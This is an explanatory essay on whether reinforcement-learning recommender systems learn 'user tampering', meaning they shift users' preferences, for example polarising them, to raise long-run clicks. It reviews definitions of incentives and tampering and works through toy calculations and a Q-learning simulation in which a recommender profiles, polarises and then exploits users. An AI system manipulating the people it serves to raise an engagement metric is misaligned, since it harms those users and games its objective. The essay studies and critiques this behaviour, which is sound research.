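# Whether recommender systems learn to tamper with their users: from strategies that exist to strategies that learners find

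## How a recommender could gain by changing its users

A recommender system is software that chooses the few items each user sees next from a collection too large to browse. Netflix uses one to suggest films, YouTube to suggest videos, and social networks to fill their feeds. Operators usually judge these systems by engagement, meaning behaviour a computer can count, such as clicks or minutes watched.

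Until fairly recently, most recommenders estimated what a user would click on now and showed that. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe a growing trend towards optimising long-term engagement instead, with YouTube and Meta among the companies leading the work. The trend has continued. *RecoMind* (2025) presents a training method for very large feeds that optimises total engagement over a whole session, and *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) also targets longer-term engagement.

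A recommender with a long-run objective can raise its score by matching items more closely to the tastes a user already has, or by recommending items that alter those tastes so that the user clicks more readily later on. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) calls the second strategy "user tampering", a term that also covers changes to the user's opinions and habits. It is often easy to show in theory that tampering would raise the score, but much less is known about whether recommenders would learn to do it under the training procedures that engineers use.

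### Recommendation as a sequence of decisions

The long-run objective comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning for problems in which a system acts repeatedly and each action may affect what happens later. Its standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which has five parts. The survey *Reinforcement learning based recommender systems* (2021) explains how each part applies to recommendation.

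The state is what the system has on record about the user at a given moment. In *RecoMind*, it consists of a numerical summary of the user's interests, the most recent items, and the user's feedback on each of those items. An action is a recommendation, either of one item or of a bundle. The reward is a number that the system computes from the user's response. In the simplest case, it is 1 for a click and 0 for anything else. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. For example, if the system shows an article, the function gives the probability that the next state will include a click on it and the probability that it won't.

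The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The quantity to maximise is the expected value of the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward from the present recommendation, r₁ the reward from the next one, and so on. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a sense of the scale: with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after fifteen steps counts as 0.86. With γ at 0 nothing counts except the immediate reward, and the literature calls a learner with this setting myopic.

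The state that a recommender records describes the user poorly. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice clicked because politics interests her, and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. They differ in their user state, which is the preferences, beliefs and moods that drive behaviour and that the recommender cannot see directly. Tampering works through the user state, because a recommendation can shift it and so change how likely the user is to click later.

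### Policies and the procedures that produce them

A policy is a rule that determines what the recommender shows next based on what it has observed. A very simple policy is "if the user clicked on the last two cooking videos, show a third." Engineers usually set up a learner to produce the policy instead of writing it by hand. A learner is a training procedure together with its data, objective and model.

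Q-learning is one common procedure. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. After each recommendation it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and η is a small step size. The policy then picks the action with the highest estimate. The term γ max Q(s′, a′) matters for tampering because it can give a high value to an item that almost nobody clicks on, provided that the item tends to lead to states with many later clicks. This term is zero when γ is 0.

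Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters directly. The learner runs the policy, records the rewards, and nudges the parameters in the direction that makes well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, these methods provably converge to a local optimum for many common types of policy, though their estimates are noisy and progress can be slow. A local optimum is a policy that no small adjustment improves, but a very different policy may still earn more.

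Both procedures learn only from actions that have been tried, so a learner also needs exploration, which means taking actions that do not currently look best in order to learn their effects. The simplest method, ε-greedy, picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the best estimate. With two actions and ε at 0.1, it picks the one that looks worse 5 percent of the time.

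For a small problem, Q-learning can store its estimates in a table with one entry for each combination of state and action, but the table grows quickly. Kasirzadeh and Evans study a toy problem with three news sources and thirty recommendations. They describe the state with six counters, which record how many items from each source were shown and how many were clicked, and these counters can take almost two million combinations of values. A real platform has vastly more items and longer histories, so its engineers use function approximation, in which a model, usually a neural network, computes the estimate from the features of the state. A network applies what it learns in one situation to similar ones, which a table cannot do. However, Q-learning with function approximation may not converge at all, whereas with a table it converges to the optimal policy if it tries every action in every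 state often enough.

### Where the worry came from

*Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017) made an early version of this argument. It described curating a social-network feed as a reinforcement-learning problem and suggested that a capable enough learner would find ways of manipulating users that the operator never intended. The paper's example is a bar owner, who can ask customers to buy more drinks, put up advertisements of people enjoying a drink, or hand out free, very salty snacks. The snacks are the worrying case because customers do not see the connection. Similarly, a feed that sells energy drinks might promote content that keeps a student awake at night.

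*Unknowable Manipulators* relies mostly on analogy for its evidence. A program playing an Atari boxing game had learned to win every time by trapping its opponent in a corner, and Albanie and colleagues expected human psychology to have similar weaknesses that could be exploited. They also gave a real-world example, though in it people, not a program, found the strategy. During the 2016 American election, companies seeking advertising revenue discovered by trial and error that carefully targeted fake political news drew enormous numbers of clicks, and they produced as much of it as they could.

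Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), brought the idea to a wide audience and stated it much more strongly. In his view, the way for an algorithm to maximise clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like to click on. People with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so the algorithm gets more clicks by making users extreme. Russell described this as already happening and counted the resurgence of fascism among its consequences.

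A year later, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) put the argument in a form that machine-learning researchers could test. The paper began with a recommender whose operator measures how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender's accuracy improves if it gets better at predicting the same users, and also if its users become easier to predict. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory material may drive away moderate readers and keep those whose clicks are easy to predict, without changing anyone's mind. The readers who stay can also change. Exposure to a fake news story makes it seem more accurate, and so presumably raises later interest in similar stories. Krueger and colleagues added, as Russell had not, that a learner may behave as though it had no incentive to change users even when the problem contains one, for instance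 because the training procedure never connects a recommendation with its later effects.

Carroll and colleagues gave a more general reason to expect such incentives. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, either because more content suits them or because strong tastes produce more engagement than weak ones. A long-run objective therefore rewards moving people towards the easier preferences. They also noted that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

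A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing...*, raised a similar objection to Russell's passage. Its writer accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would tamper with its users, but doubted that present ones did. Changing people to make them more predictable is hard, and the writer thought any gain from doing so would be lost in the noise and small compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. The post also distinguished changing people's preferences from giving them information. Someone who learns of a new YouTube channel may watch many of its videos without any change in what they want.

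This objection questions whether the strategy would be found, not whether it exists. Russell wrote that the algorithm "learns how to modify the state of its environment", as if any strategy that exists would be found. A person might find it, as in 2016. Engineers might also find it without noticing, if they try several versions of a recommender and keep whichever has the best long-run numbers. Or the learner might find it during training, which is what Russell had in mind. That requires the payoff to be visible in the data the learner receives and large enough to stand out.

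### One user and thirty recommendations

A small example illustrates what a recommender can gain by changing its user. It simplifies a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans in which a table-based Q-learner found a tampering strategy. The recommender shows one left-leaning user thirty items, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The user clicks on left-wing items with probability 0.4 and on centrist or right-wing items with probability 0.1, as the "strong left" user does in the original simulation.

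The user also reacts to items from the other side. Each right item multiplies the probability of a click on later left items by a factor p, until that probability reaches 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this reaction on research in which exposure to opposing views made people more partisan, and they say their version is greatly simplified. In their model p is random and only has to exceed 1 on average. Here p is fixed, and the values below are illustrative, not measured on real users. The example also leaves out discounting, which changes little over so short a run. With γ at 0.999, as in the original, a click on the thirtieth item still counts 97 percent as much as a click on the first.

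A recommender that takes the user as given shows thirty left items and expects 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. A tampering strategy shows some number k of right items and then left items for the rest of the session. The right items come first because the increase benefits only what follows. The expected number of clicks is

0.1k + (30 − k) × min(0.4 × pᵏ, 0.75)

The first part is the small gain from the right items, and the rest comes from the left items after the user has changed.

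| Factor p | Best number of right items | Click probability for left items afterwards | Expected clicks | Gain over 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 7 | 0.75 | 17.95 | 5.95 |
| 1.03 | 4 | 0.45 | 12.105 | 0.105 |
| 1.02 | 0 | 0.40 | 12 | 0 |

With p at 1.1, the strategy raises the total from 12 clicks to 17.95. The seven right items bring in 0.7 clicks where left items would have brought in 2.8, so the recommender gives up 2.1 clicks at the start. The remaining twenty-three items then bring in 17.25 clicks instead of 9.2. An eighth right item would not help, because the click probability has already reached its maximum.

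A single right item at the start of the session helps explain the other rows. The recommender immediately loses 0.3 expected clicks, because the item's click probability is 0.1 instead of 0.4. The item then adds 0.4 × (p − 1) to the click probability of each of the twenty-nine left items that follow. At p = 1.03 that is 0.012 per item and 0.348 in total, slightly more than the loss. At p = 1.02 the total is 0.232, so the recommender ends up with fewer clicks, and showing more right items does not change that. The threshold is about p = 1.026, below which no tampering strategy of this form exists for this user in thirty recommendations.

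Whether tampering benefits the recommender also depends on the length of the session. Even at p = 1.1, the recommender can't make up for what it loses by showing the first right item unless at least eight left items follow. At p = 1.02, tampering starts to benefit the recommender once the session reaches thirty-nine items. An operator that extends its horizon from an evening to a month can therefore bring a tampering strategy into existence, even though users respond exactly as before.

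Whether there is a tampering strategy for a recommender to find depends above all on how people respond to recommendations, and researchers disagree about that. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compares mathematical models of recommenders and their audiences. In many of the models, users' preferences drift towards whatever the system recommends; in others they drift away, and in some users grow bored. The thirty-item user becomes more left-wing when shown right-wing articles. If those articles instead made this user a little more moderate, so that p fell below 1, showing them would be a pure loss. If tastes moved towards whatever the user was shown, a feed of only left-wing items would strengthen the user's leaning and collect the extra clicks with no sacrifice at the start, and a recommender that ignored the future would make the same recommendations.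 The response can also differ from one person to the next. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, centrists do not polarise at all, so the same recommender could gain from tampering with a partisan but not with a centrist.

When p = 1.03, a tampering strategy exists and is provably optimal, but it adds only 0.105 clicks a session, or roughly one extra click in every nine or ten sessions. This gain is much smaller than the chance variation in clicks, which has a standard deviation of about 2.7 in a session of thirty left items.

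## What it means for a strategy to exist, to be learnable and to be learned

Arithmetic is enough to show that a tampering strategy exists for the thirty-item user with p at 1.03, but it can't show that any learner would find the strategy, because it doesn't involve a learner. Researchers have several easily confused terms for what lies between a strategy existing and a learner finding it. "Incentive" alone has at least three technical meanings, which lead to different conclusions about the same recommender.

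### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance, measured by accuracy, reward or another score. The incentive is revealed to a learner if the learner would come to behave this way more often than chance, given enough capacity and training experience. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves this way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

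Ordinary machine learning has a familiar example of a hidden incentive. A classifier would score better on its test if it were fitted to the test answers, so the incentive exists. But engineers keep the test out of the training data, so the classifier can't learn the answers, however large it is or however long it trains.

Something similar can happen in a news recommender that would predict clicks more accurately if some of its readers left. Myopic training hides the incentive to drive those readers away, but an outer loop, which selects among learners or settings by their results over time, may reveal it again. For example, an operator might run several versions for a month and keep the best one.

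A learner may not pursue even a revealed incentive. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it may be too hard to predict which recommendations will drive readers away, or that another way of improving the score may work better. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) adds that training may settle on a local optimum.

"Revealed" therefore describes what a learner would do under generous conditions, whereas a real learner has limited training. Suppose an operator already knows the tampering strategy for the thirty-item user and compares it with a feed of left items. The operator would need about 5,000 sessions of each at p = 1.03, but only a handful at p = 1.10, before the expected difference reached twice its standard error. With unlimited training, the incentive could be revealed to the same learner in both cases, but with a thousand sessions the learner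 might find the strategy at p = 1.10 and miss it at p = 1.03. The learner's task is also harder than the operator's, because it doesn't know in advance which strategies to compare.

### Causal influence diagrams

Kasirzadeh and Evans start by drawing the recommendation problem as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. Their diagram has a square for each recommendation, a circle for the system's record of the user, and another for the user's interests, which the record doesn't contain.

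In this diagram, a recommendation can lead to a reward by a route that designers want: the system shows an article, the user clicks on it, and the click enters the record and earns a reward. But a recommendation can also alter the user's interests, which then affect whether the user clicks on a later article. Kasirzadeh and Evans write this route as

Aₓ → θₓ₊₁ → Sₓ₊₂ → Rₓ₊₁

where A is the recommendation, θ the user's interests, S the record and R the reward. Tampering needs a route of this kind.

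The formal concept that they apply to it comes from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*. A decision-maker has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if the decision's effect on that variable matters for the reward, leaving aside everything else the decision does. More exactly, the incentive exists over a variable X if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision d gives

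E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the total reward, and both expectations are conditional on what the decision-maker has observed. In the hypothetical situation on the left side, the policy makes its usual decision, but X takes the value it would have had if the decision had been d.

The definition covers only values of X that some decision could produce. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) explain why in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. Under an older definition, which required only that control over X be useful, a chess program, for example, always had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

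The thirty-item example shows that a recommender can have a control incentive even when no tampering strategy exists. At p = 1.02, the best policy shows only left items and yields 12 expected clicks. If the recommender still showed a left item first, but the user's interests changed as though it had been a right item, the first item would bring 0.4 expected clicks and the other twenty-nine would bring 0.408 each, for a total of 12.232. Because this total differs from 12, the recommender has a control incentive over the user's interests. But the recommender has to show a right item to produce the change, and doing so loses more expected clicks than the change gains, so no tampering strategy exists at p = 1.02.

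Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows a control incentive over X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a reward. An analyst can check this without knowing any numbers. However, the same diagram describes the user at p = 1.02, 1.03 and 1.10, so the analyst can't use it to work out whether tampering would increase the reward or by how much. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't compare the strength of different incentives.

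### Learnable tampering and exploited tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans build two definitions on this framework. Under their Definition 1, user tampering is "learnable" for a recommendation algorithm if and only if the algorithm has an instrumental goal to affect the user's interests at some point. It has such a goal if it can change those interests and doing so would increase its expected reward.

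Whether tampering is learnable at p = 1.02 depends on how one reads this. The change in the user is worth 0.232 clicks, but it increases the expected reward only if one ignores the reward lost in causing it. Kasirzadeh and Evans also write of an agent that can "boost its expected reward by influencing users' interests", which suggests that they mean the net gain. On that reading, tampering is learnable at p = 1.03 but not at 1.02.

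On either reading, Definition 1 doesn't mention a learner, so tampering is equally learnable for a table-based Q-learner with a million sessions of data and for a tiny neural network with ten sessions. The definition omits the learner because incentive analysis, as Carey and colleagues explain, aims to predict behaviour without knowing how a system works, by assuming that it is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. Kasirzadeh and Evans expect that an advanced system would probably learn to tamper where it has the instrumental goal, but they state explicitly that learnability is necessary, not sufficient, for tampering to appear in a learned policy. Calling tampering "learnable" is therefore close to saying only that the strategy exists.

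Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, raise a different problem, that the same diagram can describe systems that behave differently. Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. In their diagram, no path runs from the recommendation through the user's changed opinions to the reward, so the control incentive disappears. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers commonly fit such a model to past data, which already contain the effects of earlier recommendations. If people reacted to recommendations differently, the model would be different, and so would the policy trained on it. The system would be adapting to the way it influences people, although the diagram shows no incentive to influence them. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the model must predict what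 the original user would click on, but the diagram is the same whether or not it does.

Kenton and colleagues therefore recommend changing what the actions do and seeing whether the policy changes. A rock that happens to block a pipe would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so the rock isn't directed at stopping the water. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers were more sensitive to price. For a recommender, experimenters have to make the change before training, because a finished policy is frozen and won't adapt to users who react in a new way. Training with those users might have produced a different policy.

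Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's Definition 2, an algorithm "exploits" user tampering if and only if its learned policy π makes a different recommendation from π′ in at least one state. π′ is the policy that the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. In the thirty-item example at p = 1.10, a learner that finds the best policy shows seven right items and then switches to left. If right items had no effect on the user, the same learner would show left items throughout. The policies differ, so the algorithm exploits tampering.

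Unlike "learnable" and "revealed", "exploits" describes a policy that a particular learning process has produced. The definition is difficult to apply literally. No operator can train a second recommender on real users whom recommendations don't affect, so π′ is available only in simulation. A difference in one state is also enough to meet the definition, and that can arise by chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans report small variations between policies when they retrained their recommender, and with so many possible states, two training runs in the same world could easily differ in at least one. A fair comparison would use many runs in each world and test whether policies differ more between worlds than within one.

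### Three cases that test the definitions

A myopic recommender shows the left-leaning user left items. If users become more interested in whatever they see, the user becomes more partisan. This is preference drift, a change in users' preferences while they use a recommender, whether or not the learner was rewarded for causing it. The same training would have led to left items even if the user's tastes had stayed fixed, so Definition 2 rightly doesn't count this as exploitation. This is also true for a learner with a long horizon, because left items are the best choice with or without the effect on the user.

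Under some other definitions, the myopic objective does create an incentive to influence the user. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, say that a policy influences a user if the user's preferences develop differently from how they would under a policy of doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the user. The myopic objective meets this condition because its best policy makes the user more partisan. Everitt and colleagues would call that change a side effect, because the myopic reward doesn't depend on it.

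The difference is clearest with clickbait, an example Carroll and colleagues use. Clickbait raises the immediate reward but disillusions users, who then engage less. A recommender with a one-step horizon always chooses it. The recommender has an incentive for influence in the 2024 paper's sense, but the change in its users lowers its later reward, so this is not tampering as Kasirzadeh and Evans understand it.

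Drift also means that a change in users is weak evidence about what a recommender has learned. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, ran a simulation in which users became more interested in the topics they saw. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. Krueger and colleagues make the related point that people may still change incidentally when the incentive to change them is hidden.

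Definition 2 is harder to apply to a policy that makes use of an accidental change. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues designed an objective that gives no credit for gains obtained by moving the person, and an agent that is optimal under it takes the long path. But if that agent sometimes acts at random and pushes the person by accident, it then takes the short path because the way is clear, using a change it did not set out to cause.

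A recommender can do the same. Suppose a user clicks on centrist items with probability 0.35 and on left items with probability 0.3, and each right item multiplies the probability for left items by 1.1. A myopic learner shows centrist items. During training, exploration occasionally produces two right items in a row, which raise the probability for left items to 0.363, so the learner finds that left items are best after two right ones. If users were unaffected, it would show centrist items in that state too. Because the two policies differ in that one state, Definition 2 counts the recommender as exploiting tampering. This is wrong, since the learned policy never chooses a right item and the learner was never rewarded for the effect of right items on later clicks.

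Everitt and colleagues use separate terms for two things that Definition 2 does not distinguish. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy would react to some change in it, and a control incentive if influencing it is a means to reward. The myopic recommender responds to the user's interests without using its recommendations to control them.

Farquhar and colleagues' objective suggests a better comparison than the one in Definition 2. Both training runs would take place in a world where users change, but one would give the learner no credit for gains that come through the changes it causes. A policy that only follows accidental changes would come out the same in both runs, but one that causes changes to increase its reward would not. This comparison also belongs mainly in simulations because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, experiments alone can't separate the effects that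 run through users' preferences from other effects beyond a single time step.

Drawing the line by intention is difficult because intention depends on what an agent believes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention so that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An agent that doesn't believe it can influence an outcome therefore can't intend it. A Q-learner's table contains estimates of future reward and no separate model of how users change, so there is little to examine for such a belief. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes the same difficulty for language models and for other reinforcement learners that have no explicit model of their environment.

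Engineers can also design the strategy. If they read the research on polarisation and wrote a rule that shows every left-leaning user seven right items and then left items, the rule would tamper with users, but no learner would have found it. Definition 2 doesn't settle this case, because its result depends on what counts as part of the "learning process". Kenton and colleagues discuss the same ambiguity in a thermostat. If its heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would not adapt. But designers who had known about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together do adapt. Similarly, the engineers would not have written their rule for users who don't react to right items.

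A test of whether learners discover tampering strategies has to exclude cases where people already know the strategy and build it into the system. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* similarly focuses on manipulation that designers did not intend. An intermediate case is an operator who tests many versions of a recommender on users and keeps the one with the highest long-run engagement, without knowing why it did best. If that version tampers with users, the selection process has found the strategy. This process is an outer loop that belongs with the training procedure, even though people run it.

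### From a strategy that pays to a policy that tampers

None of these definitions quite describes the event that Russell's account assumes, which is better called discovery. A learner discovers a tampering strategy when it arrives at the strategy with the data, model and training it actually has, because the strategy increases its reward. The first condition excludes strategies that only an ideal learner would find, and the second excludes drift and luck. A recommender with random initial settings could in principle manipulate its users by luck before any training, though this is unlikely.

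The argument that real recommenders will discover tampering begins with the claim that a tampering strategy pays. It then needs four further premises:

1. Training credits the learner with the delayed gain.
2. The training data contain enough of the strategy.
3. The learner's observations reveal how users have changed.
4. The learner's model and training turn this information into the strategy.

The conclusion is that the learned policy tampers with users.

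The first claim, that a strategy exists, is often the easiest to establish. Carroll and colleagues (2024) prove a general result for a simplified user who has two possible sets of preferences and, once changed, never changes back. If the recommender can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could before, every optimal policy changes the user's preferences, provided the horizon is long enough. The proof concerns optimal policies, so everything about the learner has to come from the four premises.

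In the thirty-item example at p = 1.10, the delayed gain is the extra clicks on left items in the rest of the session. If a learner receives credit only for immediate clicks, every right item counts as a loss. The first loses 0.3 clicks, and each later one loses more because the left item it replaces has become more likely to get a click. Even if the learner also receives credit for later clicks, it has no evidence about the effects of right items if its data contain only left items. It may also need to distinguish users who have become more partisan from those who haven't, in order to determine when to stop showing right items. A neural network with all this information may still converge on a feed of left items, which may be a local optimum.

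The argument depends heavily on premise 4. If the premise means that training succeeds whenever success is possible, the argument is valid but assumes most of its conclusion. The argument becomes informative only when someone specifies the model, the training method and the amount of data, and then checks what the learner does. Even then, a negative result is hard to interpret. Krueger and colleagues observe that a learner may fail to pursue an incentive because the incentive is hidden from it, or because of limited capacity, short training or chance. They built very simple test problems, which they call unit tests, to rule out the last three explanations.

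The premises are also meant to be jointly sufficient, but some may not be necessary. An outer loop could select a tampering policy even if the learner inside it gets no credit for delayed gains. If all of a recommender's users resembled the thirty-item user, it could follow a fixed schedule of seven right items and twenty-three left ones just by counting the items it had shown. So if a premise fails for a particular recommender, the argument no longer gives a reason to expect tampering, but the recommender may still reach the strategy another way.

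## A simulation in which a table-based learner finds the strategy

All four premises hold in a simulation that Kasirzadeh and Evans built, and their learner found a tampering strategy. They posted a first version of the work in 2021 and published the paper in August 2023 at a conference on AI, ethics and society. Their problem is harder than the thirty-item example because the recommender starts each session without knowing which of five users it is serving.

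### Five users and six counters

At the start of each thirty-item session, the users click on items from the three sources with these probabilities:

| User | Left-wing item | Centrist item | Right-wing item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

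Right-wing items affect left-leaning users as in the thirty-item example, and left-wing items affect right-leaning users in the same way, but in the opposite direction. In one version of the paper, the factor p is drawn at random between 1.01 and 1.10, with an average of 1.055. That is well above the threshold of about 1.026 beyond which tampering increases the expected clicks from the strong-left user. If p were always 1.055, the best sequence for a user known to be strong-left would be eleven right-wing items followed by nineteen left-wing ones. The expected total would be 14.8 clicks, compared with 12 from left-wing items alone.

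The learner receives much less information than that. Its only inputs are its six counters of items shown and clicked, and a reward of 1 for each click. For each training session, the simulation picks one of the five users at random. After training, Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the policy for 10,000 sessions with each user and recorded how often it chose each source at each point in the session.

### Profiling, polarising and satisfying the user

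With the two left-leaning users, the policy shows centrist and left-wing items for roughly the first quarter of the session, and the user's clicks indicate what kind of user this is. In the second quarter it shows mostly right-wing items, which these users rarely click on. In the second half it shows mostly left-wing items, which they now click on more often than they did at the start. The policy does the reverse with right-leaning users.

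The policy needs the profiling phase because every session begins with all six counters at zero. A policy that always picks the action with the highest estimate therefore gives every user the same first item, and it can treat users differently only after they have responded differently.

Right-wing items predominate in the second quarter across 10,000 sessions, which is hard to explain unless they increase later reward. Profiling alone would produce some of them. A left-leaning user who happens to ignore the first few left-wing items looks like someone with other tastes, so even a recommender with no effect on its users would try another source. But this would happen too rarely to make right-wing items predominate. The strong-left user ignores four left-wing items in a row with probability 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent, and the moderate-left user with probability 0.7⁴, or 24 percent.

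The centrist user, whom nothing polarises, is shown items roughly in proportion to their initial preferences instead of such a sequence. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as evidence that the recommender has recognised that it can't influence centrists. But showing this user only centrist items would earn 12 clicks a session, compared with 9 for showing items strictly in proportion, so a policy that had identified the user as a centrist would not spread its recommendations in this way. A simpler possible explanation is that the mixture comes from averaging over many sessions, in some of which a centrist's early clicks resembled a partisan's. The policy responds to patterns of clicks, and it may treat centrists differently only because their patterns differ.

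Kasirzadeh and Evans also ran the policy on four users who had not appeared in training. Two were more extreme than any of the original five, with a click probability of 0.5 for their own side and 0.05 for everything else. The other two disliked the centre. One clicked on left-wing items with probability 0.35, right-wing items with 0.2 and centrist items with 0.05, and the other had the left and right probabilities swapped. The same three phases appeared, so the policy works for more than the exact probabilities it was trained on. But the test was mild, because the new users produce the same kinds of counts as the old ones and the policy can look up entries that training had already filled in. A user who reacted differently to opposing items would have been a harder test.

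Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training several times, and the learner found the same policy each time, with small variations. The tampering policy is therefore unlikely to be a chance result of a single run.

### A simpler policy that earned about as much

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with two others. One chose at random. The other chose at random for the first ten items, then recommended whichever source had the highest click rate so far in the session. This second policy made no use of the delayed effects of its recommendations, yet it earned a total reward similar to the learned policy's.

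Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying. If policies that don't tamper can earn about as much, the learner had very little to gain by tampering, yet it ended up tampering every time. They concede that the simpler policy may make a few polarising recommendations by chance.

Those chance recommendations matter more than the concession implies, because they give the simpler policy part of the gain from tampering even though it never learned to tamper. Ten random items include 3.3 right-wing ones on average. With p at 1.055, those 3.3 items raise the strong-left user's click probability for left-wing items from 0.40 to about 0.48. If the policy then correctly settles on left-wing items, its expected total is about 11.7 clicks over the session, of which roughly 1.7 come from the change in the user.

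A rough version of the learned policy comes close to this. If it shows the strong-left user four left-wing and three centrist items, then eight right-wing items, then fifteen left-wing ones, the expected total is 11.9 clicks. Following the same seven profiling items with only left-wing items would bring 11.1, so the polarising phase adds about 0.8. These figures are illustrative, since the real policy varies with the user's clicks, but they show how a policy that tampers deliberately and one that polarises by accident could get nearly the same number of clicks.

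Random recommendations can change users even more. Thirty random items contain ten right-wing ones on average and would leave the strong-left user with a click probability of about 0.67 for left-wing items, compared with 0.61 after the eight right-wing items in the rough version above. The random recommender gains little from this, because it spreads the opposing items over the whole session and keeps showing them after the user has changed. The learned policy counts as tampering because of the order of its recommendations. It shows the opposing items early, when there is still time to recover the loss they cause.

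Neither comparison policy is the one that Definition 2 calls for. That policy is easy to obtain in a simulation by setting p to 1, so that recommendations have no effect on users, and training again. Comparing it with the original learned policy would show how much of the second phase depends on the user's reaction, and running both on users who do react would show how many more clicks the original policy gets.

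The similar rewards also make it harder to generalize from this learner to others, because a learner with less data could easily miss such a small advantage. A smaller difference in reward means that an operator loses less by choosing the safe policy, but it also makes it harder for a learner to distinguish the two policies.

### What the design gave the learner

Kasirzadeh and Evans used a table because they wanted to know whether a learner could do better by tampering than without it. Deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network instead, lacks the table's guarantee of convergence, and they worried that it might settle on a good policy without tampering even when a tampering policy earned more reward. They acknowledge that deep Q-learning is more practical at industrial scale.

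This was a sensible choice for their question, but a learner that is sure to reach the optimum will tamper whenever tampering is optimal, so the experiment hardly tests premise 4, about the learner's model and training. The experiment still adds something to the arithmetic, because the learner had to find the strategy from clicks, without being given the value of p, the list of users or the idea of polarising them.

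The problem was also small enough for a table to work. Every item shown adds one to one of six tallies: left-wing and clicked, left-wing and not clicked, and the same for the other two sources. The number of ways to distribute up to thirty items over six tallies is

C(36, 6) = 1,947,792

The learner chooses an item only in the 1,623,160 of these states that come before the thirtieth recommendation. With three actions in each, the table needs about 4.9 million entries. Most entries hardly matter because they describe sessions that almost never happen, such as one in which a strong-left user clicks on twenty right-wing items. After fifteen recommendations, when the learned policy begins its final phase, only 15,504 states are possible. A million simulated sessions would visit each of these about sixty-five times on average, and the common ones far more often.

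The strategy was also easy to try. There were three sources to choose from, so a random choice picked the opposing side a third of the time, and boring a simulated user had no real consequences. The full payoff arrived within thirty steps, while the learner could still receive credit for it.

The six counters gave the learner a further advantage. A user's opinions are hidden, but in this simulation they change only when the recommender shows an opposing item, and the state records how many times that has happened. If there were only one type of user and p were fixed, the counters would determine every click probability. With five types and a random p, the learner has to infer the rest, but it can infer most of it from the clicks. On a real platform, a user's opinions also respond to friends, events and other media, which such counters would not record.

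### Does the guarantee hold when the user is partly hidden?

Kasirzadeh and Evans rely on a convergence result for Markov decision processes whose state the learner can fully observe. What happens next must depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. Their example of Alice and Bob, who have identical records but different interests, shows why a recommender's records normally fail this condition.

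The counters fail it too, because they don't record the order of events. Suppose a user is equally likely to be strong left or moderate left, p is always 1.055, and the counters show five left-wing items with three clicks and five right-wing items with none. If the left-wing items came first, the user made those three clicks before becoming more partisan. That is fairly good evidence that the user is strong left, and the probability of a click on the next left-wing item is 0.475. If the right-wing items came first, the clicks are weaker evidence, because by then a moderate user would also have been clicking more, and the probability is 0.470. The counters are identical in both cases, so the table has a single entry for two slightly different situations.

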